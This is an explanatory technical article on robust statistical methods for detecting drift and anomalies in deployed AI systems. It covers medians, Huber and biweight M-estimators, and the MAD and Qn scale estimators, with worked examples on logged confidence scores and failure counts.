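# Robust Statistics for Detecting Distribution Shift and Anomalous Behaviour in Deployed AI Systems

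## What is monitored and what counts as a change

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the right answer when some of the data is wrong, or when the data doesn't quite follow the distribution a method assumes. The median, the middle value of a sorted list, is a familiar example. If someone adds three extra zeros to one income in a survey, the median barely moves, while the mean can jump to a figure nobody in the survey earns.

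The conditions in which an AI system operates change after its release. For example, a hospital's patients grow older, a laboratory switches to a new assay, or users ask a chatbot new kinds of questions. To detect such changes, the operator compares recent numbers from the system with older ones that show its normal behaviour. But the older numbers come from logs, which contain outages, duplicate records and other faults. If the operator includes these when calculating what is normal, the comparison will be unreliable.

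Monitoring deployed AI systems is still a young practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories, from security to legal compliance. It places drift detection under "functionality", which covers whether a system continues to work as intended. Workshop participants asked how to establish performance baselines and how to set the "deviation thresholds" that should trigger a review. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

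### The numbers a running system yields

An operator can take several kinds of number from a system in use:

- input features, the variables that a model receives, such as a patient's age or the brightness of an image;
- embeddings, the long lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or an image internally;
- confidence scores, the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its own answers;
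- refusal rates, the share of requests that a language model declines to answer;
- log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a language model gave to the words or word fragments it produced;
- errors, the gaps between the model's predictions and the true outcomes.

Only the errors require labels (the true outcomes). Errors are the most direct evidence that a model has got worse, but labels tend to come late. A model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 90 days has no label for today's patients until 90 days have passed. Dolin and colleagues describe labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or missing. They discuss substitutes such as readmission within 30 days, but warn that a substitute may be noisy or lose its value over time. Rao and colleagues add that there is often no reliable reference for judging text written by a language model.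 Much monitoring therefore relies on inputs and outputs, which are available at once but are only indirect evidence of correctness.

The choice of summary also matters, because a daily average over all patients can hold steady while the model fails for one group.

### From readings to an alarm

To set up a monitor, the operator chooses a reference window of past observations to represent normal behaviour. The software summarises these observations, usually by their level and spread, and this summary is the baseline. The software then measures how far the recent observations, called the test window, lie from the baseline. A test window may be as short as a single day. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm and somebody investigates. The comparison is repeated for each new test window. A fixed baseline keeps the same reference window, such as the first month after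 launch, while a rolling baseline uses one that moves forward over time.

Dolin and colleagues treat the same procedure as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the sample collected before deployment, *D*₀, and the sample collected afterwards, *D*₁, come from the same distribution. The monitor computes a test statistic *T*(*D*₀, *D*₁) and rejects the null hypothesis if *T* exceeds a critical value *c*. This framing is useful because *c* controls the false alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. Since a shift does not always harm the model, Dolin and colleagues set up a separate test for whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount.

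To control false alarms, every test that Dolin and colleagues recommend requires independent observations that all follow one distribution within each window. They object to a rival family of methods on the ground that hospital data, which are correlated over time and between sites, violate such conditions, but the objection applies just as much to the tests they recommend.

In the simplest case the test window holds a single value *x*, and the distance is the z-score:

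*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and the standard deviation taken from the reference window. A common rule raises an alarm when *z* lies beyond 3 in either direction. For data that follow a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, that happens about 27 times in 10,000.

Two distributions can have the same level and spread but different shapes. Confidence scores that form a bell curve around 80 with a standard deviation of 5, for example, have the same mean and spread as scores of which half are 75 and half are 85. To detect such a change, a monitor has to compare whole distributions, and three measures are common. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test computes the share of each sample at or below each possible value and takes the largest gap between the two shares. The population stability index sorts the observations into bins, multiplies the change in each bin's share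 by the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one, and adds up the results. Maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two observations are, to compare the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples.

Dolin and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for moderately sized samples and maximum mean discrepancy for high-dimensional data, provided the operator finds a suitable kernel. The population stability index appears in *Model Monitoring and Robustness of In-Use Machine Learning Models* (2023), which describes experiments on detecting image noise for a task related to autonomous driving.

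### Outliers, anomalies and shifts

An outlier, an anomaly or a distribution shift can trigger an alarm. An outlier is a single observation far from the bulk of the data, whatever its cause. An anomaly is an observation, or a run of observations, that the normal process would rarely produce. A distribution shift is a lasting change in the probability distribution of the system's inputs, outputs or errors.

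*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) treats "anomaly" and "outlier" as synonyms, the first used in machine learning and the second in statistics. In monitoring, it is useful to distinguish them. If a daily average that normally varies between 78 and 82 is exactly 80.00 for three weeks, no single day is an outlier, but the run is a clear anomaly and probably a sign that the logging has frozen.

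The size of the data set also affects what counts as rare. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives the example of a value of 3 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that a single observation is at least 3 is 0.00135. The probability that the largest of 40 observations is at least 3 is 0.053, and for 100 observations it is 0.126. An operator who checks 100 ordinary readings should therefore not be too surprised to find one that high.

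Faulty records do not always stand out, either. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example of twenty measurements, nineteen between 7.36 and 7.92 and an obvious outlier at 17.64. In the example, an investigation finds that an incorrectly set instrument produced the 17.64 and three of the ordinary-looking values. Iglewicz and Hoaglin call an observation that does not come from the intended source a contaminant. A rule based on distance finds outliers, so it finds contaminants only when they lie far from the other values. The two therefore advise looking for the cause of an outlier before discarding it, because the same cause may have spoiled readings that nobody suspects.

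Distribution shifts come in three main kinds. Let *x* stand for a model's input and *y* for the true outcome.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the distribution of outcomes given an input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, if a clinic begins to serve an older population, its model receives data from more elderly patients, but an 80-year-old with given symptoms faces the same risk as before.

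In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes, *p*(*y*), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, *p*(*x*|*y*), stays the same. Suppose readmissions become rarer at a hospital, but the patients who do return resemble those who returned before. A model trained on data with the old rate will then predict too many readmissions.

In concept drift, *p*(*y*|*x*) changes. For example, after surgeons adopt a safer technique, a patient has a lower risk of complications than a patient with an identical record had the year before.

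The types of shift overlap. Dolin and colleagues classify a fall in readmission rates as concept drift. When an outcome becomes rarer, its probability for a patient with a given record also falls, by Bayes' rule, so *p*(*y*|*x*) changes too. Their strict definition of concept drift requires the inputs to stay the same, a condition they concede often fails in practice.

Concept drift on its own does not change the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs, so no statistic computed from the model's confidence scores can detect it. If the inputs follow the same distribution as before and nobody has altered the model, its confidence scores also follow the same distribution, and only the errors change.

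### One fault in ten days

Even a change that does appear in the scores can go undetected. Suppose an operator logs a classifier's mean confidence each day on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reference window holds these ten values:

80, 81, 79, 80, 82, 78, 81, 80, 79, 40

The 40 is a logging fault; the model behaved normally that day. The mean of the ten values is 76, which is lower than the value on any of the nine good days. The standard deviation is 12.7, compared with 1.2 for the nine good days alone.

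On the eleventh day confidence really falls, to 70. Its z-score is (70 − 76) / 12.7 = −0.47, so there is no alarm. Against the nine good days alone, the z-score would be −8.2. With the fault in the baseline, the three-standard-deviation rule raises no alarm for values between 37.9 and 114.1. The upper limit is above the top of the scale, so no rise in confidence could trigger an alarm.

The rule does not expose the fault, because the logged value of 40 scores (40 − 76) / 12.7 = −2.83. It would also have missed a worse fault, since a logged value of 0 would have scored −2.84.

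The reason is arithmetic. Take *n* values, all equal except for one that differs from the others by an amount *d*. That one value pulls the mean towards itself by *d*/*n*, which leaves it at a distance of *d*(*n* − 1)/*n* from the mean. It also raises the standard deviation from zero to *d*/√*n*. Divide the distance by the standard deviation, and *d* cancels:

largest possible *z* = (*n* − 1)/√*n*

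Any variation among the other values lowers the score. The highest possible score in a set of ten values is 2.85, so a three-standard-deviation rule cannot flag any value in a ten-value window. Shiffler published this bound in 1988 and concluded that small data sets cannot contain outliers beyond four standard deviations. By the formula, a score above 4 requires at least 18 values.

Statisticians call this effect masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert define it as outliers affecting a classical fit so strongly that the fit no longer reveals them. In the opposite error, swamping, good observations look like outliers. They illustrate masking with five measurements of a length, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28, the fourth of which has a misplaced decimal point. The wrong value has a z-score of only 1.79, which to two decimals is the highest possible for five values. NIST uses the word more narrowly in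 its notes on the Grubbs test, which checks for a single outlier, to mean that additional outliers interfere with the test.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across masking in a real monitoring system. They had usage data from more than 600,000 disk drives in backup servers, arranged in groups of 14, and computed each drive's z-score within its group. No score exceeded 3.474, which is (14 − 1)/√14, the largest z-score possible in a group of 14. The team that supplied the data had attributed this limit to some physical property of the drives. Masking mattered in practice because these groups survive two failed disks but lose data at the third, and a slow disk slows its whole group.

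Having several outliers lowers the maximum possible score further. For *k* outliers among *n* values, Chamness and Traylor derive a limit of √((*n* − 1)(*n* − *k*)/(*nk*)), which would be 1.90 for two faulty days in a ten-day window. This limit holds only under their assumption that the outliers are equal. If one lies much farther out than the rest, its score can still approach (*n* − 1)/√*n*. In their worked example, they also mistakenly state that 55 observations are enough for a cut-off of 4 with up to five outliers, whereas their formula gives 86.

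A longer window raises the maximum possible score but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the window has 100 days, of which 99 vary as the nine good days do and one has a faulty reading of 40. The standard deviation is now about 4.2 and the fault scores roughly −9.5, so the rule catches it. But if the faulty reading stays in the window, a new reading of 70 scores only about −2.3 and raises no alarm. Operators have this problem if they compute the mean and standard deviation automatically and never remove faulty readings from the window. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) repeats the 2013 finding of Leys and colleagues that using an interval of three standard deviations around the mean remains common practice for detecting outliers.

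The classical rule fits all the data and then looks for values far from the fit. A robust method, as Rousseeuw and Hubert describe it, first looks for a fit close to the one that clean data would have given, and then measures how far each observation lies from it. A single extreme value can move the mean by any amount, but the median can tolerate up to half of the data being anomalous, as *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) notes. In the ten-day window, the median is 80, the same as it would have been without the fault, and the reading of 70 scores about −6.7 when the measure of spread also resists outliers. Robust methods therefore base the baseline on the majority of the data, which works only while most of the reference window comes from normal operation.

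## Estimating the normal level with M-estimators

A faulty record hardly moves the median, however extreme its value, but the median also discards much of the information in the good records. M-estimators are a family of estimates that includes the mean and the median. Those in between combine most of the mean's precision with much of the median's resistance to faulty records.

### Huber's contamination model

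In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber asked how to estimate the centre of data that are mostly, but not entirely, well behaved. In his contamination model, an observation comes from a normal distribution Φ with probability 1 − ε and from an unknown distribution *H* with probability ε:

*F* = (1 − ε)Φ + ε*H*

In a log of daily confidence scores, ε would be the share of faulty days and *H* would describe whatever values the faults produce.

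Even mild contamination makes the mean much less precise. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, describes an example John Tukey studied in 1960, where *H* is a normal distribution with the same centre as the good data and three times the spread. If ε is 0.1, the variance of the mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 times its value on clean data. The median does no better here, since its variance is also about 1.8 times that of the mean on clean data.

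Huber looked for the estimate with the smallest worst-case variance over all symmetric choices of *H*. His solution lies between the mean and the median. The version commonly used today has a variance of 1.3 in Tukey's example.

### Loss functions

An M-estimate of level is the value *θ* that minimises a sum of losses over the observations:

Σ *ρ*((*xᵢ* − *θ*)/*s*)

Here *ρ* is the loss function and *s* is the spread of the good data. In the ten-day window, *s* is 1.4826, the median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1 multiplied by a constant that makes it comparable with a standard deviation. At the minimum the derivative of the sum is zero, so with *ψ* for the derivative of *ρ*,

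Σ *ψ*((*xᵢ* − *θ*)/*s*) = 0

The function *ψ* determines how hard each observation pulls on the estimate. Write *u* for an observation's distance from *θ* in units of *s*.

- **Mean:** *ρ*(*u*) = *u*²/2 and *ψ*(*u*) = *u*. The pull grows in proportion to the distance, without limit.
- **Median:** *ρ*(*u*) = |*u*|, and *ψ*(*u*) is +1 or −1. Every observation pulls equally hard, so the sum is zero when as many lie above *θ* as below.
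- **Huber's estimator:** *ρ*(*u*) = *u*²/2 up to a distance *c*, and *c*|*u*| − *c*²/2 beyond it. The pull grows with distance until it reaches *c*, then stays there.
- **Tukey's biweight:** *ρ*(*u*) = (*c*²/6)[1 − (1 − (*u*/*c*)²)³] up to a distance *c*, and *c*²/6 beyond it. The pull, *ψ*(*u*) = *u*(1 − (*u*/*c*)²)², rises at first, peaks at *c*/√5 and falls back to zero at *c*.

Huber's estimator treats nearby observations as the mean does and distant ones as the median does. The biweight gives distant observations no weight. Statisticians call such an estimator redescending because *ψ* returns to zero.

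### Influence, breakdown and efficiency

Three measures describe what each choice of loss costs and gains.

The influence function measures how a small amount of contamination at a point *x* affects an estimate. It is the shift caused by mixing a tiny share ε of observations with the value *x* into the data, divided by ε. For an M-estimator, it is proportional to *ψ*, so a bounded *ψ* limits how far any single record can shift the estimate.

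The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate to an arbitrarily wrong value. Efficiency is an estimator's precision on clean, normally distributed data, as a share of the best attainable precision. The median's efficiency is 64%, so the median of 100 clean observations is about as precise as the mean of 64.

| Estimator | Largest influence (standard normal data) | Influence of a very distant value | Breakdown point | Efficiency |
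|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unlimited | unlimited | 1/*n*, which tends to 0 | 100% |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.25 | 50% | 64% |
| Huber, *c* = 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 50% | 95% |
| Biweight, *c* = 4.685 | 1.77 | 0 | usually below 50% | 95% |

*Robust Linear Regression* (2014) gives the same efficiencies and tuning constants for regression, where least absolute deviations replaces the median. A larger *c* makes either estimator more precise on clean data but less resistant to faults. In Huber's theory, *c* = 1.345 is best when about 6% of the data are contaminated, which is plausible for many logs.

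The breakdown points in the table assume that the estimate of *s* also withstands the bad data. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) explains that the breakdown point of a redescending estimator depends on the data and the scale. A careful procedure can bring it back to 50%. The R method that RDocumentation describes first computes a highly resistant estimate of level and scale, then holds that scale fixed while fitting the biweight.

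An estimate with a breakdown point of 50% can still be inaccurate when 40% of the data are corrupted. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) therefore study how many observations someone would have to change to move an estimate by a given amount. Suppose there are ten clean days, the nine good days from the earlier example and one more day with a value of 80, and *s* is held at 1.4826. By their formula, replacing one of these with a bad day can move Huber's estimate by at most 0.44, replacing two by 0.87, three by 1.43 and four by 2.0. Replacing five can move it by any amount. An operator who needs the baseline to be accurate to within one point can therefore tolerate two bad days in ten.

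### Computing the estimate

No simple formula gives *θ* for Huber's estimator or the biweight, because the pull of each observation depends on *θ* itself. The usual method is iteratively reweighted least squares, which turns the problem into a series of weighted averages. It gives each observation the weight *w*(*u*) = *ψ*(*u*)/*u*, the definition used in *psi functions*. With these weights, the equation for *θ* becomes Σ *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *θ*) = 0, whose solution is

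*θ* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

The steps are as follows:

1. Start with the median of the window.
2. Compute a robust scale *s* and keep it fixed.
3. Divide each observation's distance from the current *θ* by *s*, and compute its weight.
4. Take the weighted average of the observations as the new *θ*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until *θ* stops changing.

In the ten-day window, nine values lie between 78 and 82, and the tenth is the faulty 40. The median is 80 and *s* is 1.4826.

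For Huber's estimator, an observation has a weight of 1 if it lies within 1.345 × 1.4826 = 1.994 of *θ*. Beyond that, its weight is 1.994 divided by its distance from *θ*. In the first round, the 40 lies 40 points from the median and has a weight of 0.05. The 78 and the 82 lie just over the limit and have weights of 0.997. The weighted average is 79.78, the second round gives 79.753, and the estimate settles at 79.75. If the fault had logged 0 instead of 40, the estimate would be the same, because an observation's influence stops growing once it is more than 1.994 from *θ*.

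For the biweight, the cut-off is 4.685 × 1.4826 = 6.95. The 40 lies far outside it, so it has zero weight. The other nine values are symmetric around 80, so the weighted average is 80 and the procedure stops after one round.

The eleventh day's reading of 70 scores −6.6 against Huber's estimate and −6.7 against the biweight's, so either would raise an alarm.

The median would have detected this fall just as well. Huber's estimator is more useful when changes are small compared with the daily variation, because the median needs about one and a half times as many observations to reach the same precision.

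### Why the biweight needs a good start

Huber's loss is convex, which means that its graph never curves downwards. A sum of convex functions has no separate local minima, so the procedure reaches the same minimum from any starting point. *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators* (2019) states that Huber's loss also gives a unique solution in regression, whether or not the data contain outliers.

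The biweight's loss levels off, so it can't be convex, and the summed loss can have several local minima. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) notes that this is true of every redescending estimator.

Suppose the procedure starts at 40 instead of at the median of the ten-day window. All nine good values then lie beyond the cut-off and have zero weight, while the faulty value has a weight of 1. The weighted average is therefore 40, and the procedure stops there. This is a local minimum with a total loss of 32.9, compared with 6.2 at 80. If the procedure starts at 60, every observation has zero weight, so the weighted average is undefined.

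Starting at the median avoids both problems here. But when a large minority of the data forms a second cluster, even a reasonable starting point can lead to the wrong minimum. One precaution is to run the procedure from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total loss.

### Testing whether the level has changed

A monitor often has to compare a whole test window with the reference window. For this it needs the standard error of each M-estimate, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. In the notation used here, the formula that Ke and Avella Medina give is

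SE = *s* √(Σ *ψ*(*uᵢ*)²) / Σ *ψ*′(*uᵢ*)

where *ψ*′ is the derivative of *ψ*. For Huber's estimator, *ψ*′ is 1 for an observation within the limit and 0 for one beyond it, so the denominator simply counts the observations within the limit. In the reference window there are eight of them, and the standard error is 0.49.

Suppose the next ten days give 78, 79, 77, 78, 80, 76, 79, 78, 77 and 100. The system's confidence has fallen by two points, and a second logging fault has produced the 100. Huber's estimate for this window is 78.25, also with a standard error of 0.49. The test statistic is the difference divided by its own standard error:

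*z* = (78.25 − 79.75) / √(0.49² + 0.49²) = −2.2

This lies beyond ±1.96, the usual limit for a false alarm rate of 5%, so the test detects the fall. The biweight gives estimates of 80 and 78 and a statistic of −3.5. The ordinary means instead rise from 76.0 to 80.2, because the old fault produced low values and the new one produced high values. This difference is far from significant.

Huber's estimator estimates the fall at 1.5 points instead of the true 2 because each fault still shifts the estimate by a quarter of a point. The limit of 1.96 also relies on a normal approximation that is rough for ten observations.

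Even when a test uses a resistant estimate, a single observation can change its result. Ke and Avella Medina reanalysed a trial of calcium and blood pressure in which ten men took calcium and eleven took a placebo. Their test with Huber's loss found no significant difference at the 5% level, but changing one observation could have reversed that result. At the 0.1% level, changing one observation could not have reversed it. Windows of ten days are about as small as these groups, so an operator should be wary of an alarm that only just passes the threshold.

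### Independence and a common regime

The standard error formula assumes that observations are independent. Daily readings often resemble those of the day before, and when they do, the formula usually gives too small a value and the test raises too many alarms.

M-estimators also need most of the reference window to come from one regime, a period in which the system has a single normal level. Suppose a window contains six days around 80 and then four around 70:

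80, 81, 79, 80, 82, 78, 70, 71, 69, 70

Although a clear majority of days come from the earlier regime, Huber's estimate is 76.2 and the biweight's is 76.3, close to the mean of 76.0. The system was not near 76 on any of these days. The four low values have raised the MAD from 1 to 3, which makes *s* three times as large, so neither estimator now treats the values around 70 as outliers.

Zhang, Pein and Eckley (2026), in *Detection of collective and point anomalies in the presence of trend*, meet the same difficulty when estimating trends. They report that standard robust methods work well with isolated anomalies but poorly with long runs, which can contain many points and lie on one side of the trend. They therefore fit the biweight repeatedly to different samples of short segments, hoping that at least one sample avoids every anomalous run. They then keep the trend that gives the lowest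 cost when they search the remaining data for anomalies. The repeated fits also reduce the problem of local minima, but the method still needs enough normal segments to fit.

### A reliable scale

The scale determines which observations count as distant. In the original ten-day window, the fault inflates the ordinary standard deviation to 12.7. If an operator used that as the scale, the limits meant to exclude the fault would widen, and Huber's estimate would fall from 79.75 to 78.1 and the biweight's from 80 to 78.6.

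A robust scale reduces this problem but does not remove it. Klooster and Nielsen simulated samples of 100 observations, with 80 good values from a standard normal distribution and 20 outliers placed together above the largest good value. The table shows each estimate's average error, in standard deviations of the good data, when the outliers lay 1 or 3 units above that value.

| Estimator | Outliers 1 unit above | Outliers 3 units above |
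|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huber, true scale | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Huber, scale from the MAD | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biweight, true scale | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Biweight, scale from the MAD | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The MAD overestimated the spread in these samples, so both estimators gave the outliers too much weight. The biweight lost most of its advantage, and with the closer outliers it did slightly worse than Huber's estimator. The median had a smaller error than Huber's estimator throughout, although it is much less efficient on clean data. The median may therefore be the better choice for a log with many faults on the same side.

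The biweight can also fail when the scale is too small. In a simulation with 40 outliers among 100 observations, Klooster and Nielsen found that the biweight estimate settled on the outliers once the scale fell below about 0.65 of its true value.

They suggest least trimmed squares as an alternative. This method chooses the *h* observations that lie closest together and takes their mean. In the simulation with 20 outliers, its error was at most 0.004, whether *h* was known or estimated from the data. However, its efficiency depends on *h*, and is about 7% when *h* is only half of a clean normal sample.

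### Symmetry

The mean, the median and every M-estimator discussed here estimate the centre of symmetry when the data are symmetric, but they estimate different values when the data are skewed. Latency, the time a system takes to answer, is a common example of skewed data because most answers arrive quickly and a few take very long.

Suppose latencies follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 milliseconds. The median is then 693, and Huber's estimate, with the scale taken from the MAD, tends to 834. All three are valid measures of different things. The mean determines the total time spent on requests, and the median describes a typical user's wait.

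A change in the distribution's shape can therefore look like a change in its level. If the latencies became symmetric around the same mean of 1,000, Huber's estimate would rise from 834 to 1,000, and a test based on it would show a 20% increase in level even though the mean had not changed.

If the slowest tenth of requests began to take twice as long, the mean would rise to 1,330, but neither the median nor Huber's estimate would move, because those requests already had the maximum influence on both estimates. An operator who cares about slow answers should track a high percentile of latency alongside the M-estimate.

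## Estimating the normal spread

A confidence reading of 70 is alarming if daily readings normally vary by one point, but not if they vary by ten. The standard deviation measures this variation poorly when a log contains faults, as the ten-day window showed.

### The median absolute deviation

The MAD is the median distance of the observations from their median:

MAD = median(|*xᵢ* − median(*x*)|)

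The median of the ten-day window is 80, and the daily distances from it are 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 40. The two middle values of the sorted distances are both 1, so the MAD is 1. If the faulty reading had been 0 instead of 40, the largest distance would have been 80 and the MAD would still have been 1.

For normal data the MAD is smaller than the standard deviation, so it needs a correction factor. By definition, half of the observations lie within one MAD of the median. In a symmetric distribution, a quarter then lie more than one MAD above the median, which makes the median plus one MAD the 75th percentile. The 75th percentile of a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* is *μ* + 0.6745*σ*. So MAD = 0.6745*σ*, and

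*σ* = MAD / 0.6745 = 1.4826 × MAD

The scaled MAD of the ten-day window is 1.48, close to the standard deviation of 1.2 for the nine good days.

Distributions other than the normal need different factors. For a symmetric distribution, *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* gives the rule of dividing the MAD by the 75th percentile of the assumed distribution, standardised to a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the factor is 2.04. Using 1.4826 on such data underestimates the standard deviation by 27%. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which compares methods for monitoring batteries, warns that the usual factor can make detection inaccurate when the data are not normal.

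The factor also needs an adjustment for small samples. With ten normal observations, the scaled MAD is on average about 8% too low. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses simulation to find corrections for samples of up to 100 observations and reports that they improve the estimates considerably.

### The robust z-score

The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the scaled MAD:

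*z* = (*x* − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The new reading of 70 has a score of (70 − 80) / 1.4826 = −6.7. The faulty reading of 40 has a score of −27, so the three-standard-deviation rule now flags it as well.

Some software omits the factor. Without it, the value 70 gets a score of −10, and a cut-off of 3 corresponds to only 2.02 standard deviations. This raises the false alarm rate for normal data from 0.27% to 4.3%. An operator should therefore check which version a package uses before choosing a cut-off.

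The MAD's main weakness is its low efficiency, only 37%. In a window of ten observations, the scaled MAD is typically off by about a third of the true spread. If the estimate is a third too low, a cut-off of 3 works like a cut-off of 2, and the false alarm rate rises to 4.6%.

### Alternatives to the MAD

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For normal data it equals 1.349*σ*, so dividing it by 1.349 estimates the standard deviation. If we define the quartiles as the medians of the lower and upper halves of the data, the ten-day window has quartiles of 79 and 81, and the estimate is 2 / 1.349 = 1.48. Software packages define quartiles differently, which matters in small samples. For the same window, the default method in the R programming language gives 1.30, and the formula in *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) gives 2.22.

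Faults can distort the interquartile range once they make up a quarter of the data. If the values logged on the eighth and ninth days had also been 40, the lower quartile would be 40 and the estimate based on the interquartile range would be 30.4, while the scaled MAD would be 2.2.

Rousseeuw and Croux proposed two more precise estimators in *Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (1993). Both use the distances between pairs of observations, so neither needs an estimate of the centre.

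To compute *Sₙ*, the software finds each observation's median distance to the others, takes the median of these medians and multiplies it by 1.1926. In the ten-day window, seven of the medians are 1, two are 2 and the one for the faulty reading is 40. Their median is 1, so *Sₙ* is 1.19.

For *Qₙ*, the software sorts the distances between all pairs and picks the *k*th smallest, where

*k* = *h*(*h* − 1)/2 and *h* = ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1

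The brackets mean rounding down. With ten observations, *h* is 6 and *k* is 15. This choice of *k* makes *Qₙ* resistant to faults. Any six good observations form 15 pairs, so if at least six of the ten are good, the 15th smallest distance cannot exceed the largest distance between two good observations.

The ten-day window has 45 pairs. Five have a distance of 0 and sixteen have a distance of 1, so the 15th smallest distance is 1.

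For large normal samples, the *k*th smallest distance is roughly the first quartile. The difference between two normal observations has a standard deviation of √2*σ*, and a quarter of the distances are below 0.4506*σ*. The factor for *Qₙ* is therefore 1 / 0.4506 = 2.2191. Many sources print 2.2219, which R Documentation's *Robust Location-Free Scale Estimate More Efficient than MAD* traces to a typing error in the first papers. *Exact Online Qₙ Estimation* (Nunkesser, 2026) reports that the error also reached an international standard, ISO 13528. The error changes the estimate by only about one part in a thousand.

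Either constant gives *Qₙ* = 2.22 for the ten-day window before the small-sample correction. The correction is large for ten values. It multiplies the estimate by 0.720, which reduces it to 1.60.

An M-estimator of scale, or M-scale, applies a loss function to the distances from the centre. It is the value *s* that solves

(1/*n*) Σ *ρ*((*xᵢ* − *θ*)/*s*) = *δ*

Here *θ* is the estimated level and *δ* is the average loss that normal data with a standard deviation of 1 would have. If *s* is too small, the scaled distances are too large and the average loss exceeds *δ*, so the software increases *s* until the average loss equals *δ*. Setting *ρ*(*u*) = *u*² and *δ* = 1 gives the ordinary standard deviation around *θ*. Setting the loss to 0 up to a scaled distance of 0.6745 and to 1 beyond it, with *δ* = 1/2, gives the scaled MAD.

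The biweight loss, rescaled to a maximum of 1, is a smoother choice. With *c* = 1.548 and *δ* = 1/2, it gives 1.42 for the ten-day window.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Estimate for the ten-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1/*n*, which tends to 0 | 100% | 12.7 |
| Interquartile range / 1.349 | 25% | 37% | 1.48 |
| 1.4826 × MAD | 50% | 37% | 1.48 |
| Biweight M-scale | 50% | 54% | 1.42 |
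| *Sₙ* | 50% | 58% | 1.19 |
| *Qₙ*, corrected | 50% | 82% | 1.60 |

*Qₙ* is the most precise of the resistant estimators, but faults below the breakdown point affect it more than they affect the MAD. In the window with three faulty days, the corrected *Qₙ* is 3.2, compared with 2.2 for the scaled MAD. The MAD is therefore safer for a log with many faults, while *Qₙ* is more precise for a mostly clean one.

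Computing time used to be an objection to using *Qₙ* for rolling baselines, because a window of 51 observations already has 1,275 pairs. But when one observation leaves the window and another enters, 96.1% of the pairs stay the same. Nunkesser uses this overlap to update the estimate instead of recomputing it. In a test on synthetic normal data with windows of 51, the update program made 1.14 million updates per second.

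### When the estimate explodes or shrinks to zero

Scale estimates can fail in two ways. In the first, which Rousseeuw calls explosion, outliers inflate the estimate without limit, and real changes then have low z-scores. In the second, implosion, the estimate shrinks to zero because too many values are identical. Even a trivial change can then raise an alarm, because the z-score divides by the estimate. The breakdown point of a scale estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can cause either failure.

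With the M-scale, a designer balances these risks by choosing *δ*. The scale *s* is set so that the average loss equals *δ*, where the loss for each value is at most 1. Very distant outliers each add 1 to the sum, so if their share exceeds *δ*, no finite *s* can bring the average down to *δ*. Values exactly at the centre add nothing, so if their share exceeds 1 − *δ*, the average stays below *δ* however small *s* becomes. Setting *δ* to 1/2 protects equally against both.

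Implosion is common in monitoring because many metrics are constant on most days. Suppose a service logs these numbers of failed requests over ten days:

0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0

If more than half of days have no failures, the median and the MAD of the daily failure count are both 0. A score that divides the distance from the median by the MAD is then infinite for any day with failures, whether one or a thousand, and undefined (0/0) for a day without any.

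Rounding can cause the same problem. If a log of whole numbers contains five readings of 80 and five of 81, the MAD is 0.5, but *Qₙ* is 0 because 20 of the 45 pairs have equal values. An operator who switches from the MAD to *Qₙ* for its efficiency should check for ties first.

There are several remedies, each with a cost:

- The operator can set a minimum spread. With a minimum of 0.5 and a cut-off of 3, two failures raise an alarm and one does not. But the operator's judgement then determines the alarm, and too high a minimum hides real changes.
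- The software can switch to the mean distance from the median, multiplied by 1.2533, whenever the MAD is zero. For the failure counts this gives a spread of 0.38, and a day with two failures scores 5.3. A single extreme value can inflate the mean distance, however. If the day with two failures had logged 500 instead, a new day with 100 failures would score only 1.6.
- *Qₙ* allows a larger *k*, an option that R Documentation describes as less robust. For the failure counts, *k* must be at least 29 to give a result above zero. Two bad values in ten can then inflate the estimate without limit.
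- The operator can record unrounded values where they exist. For true counts, a model of how often failures occur is usually better than a z-score, but it needs an assumed distribution and a rate that faults have not distorted.

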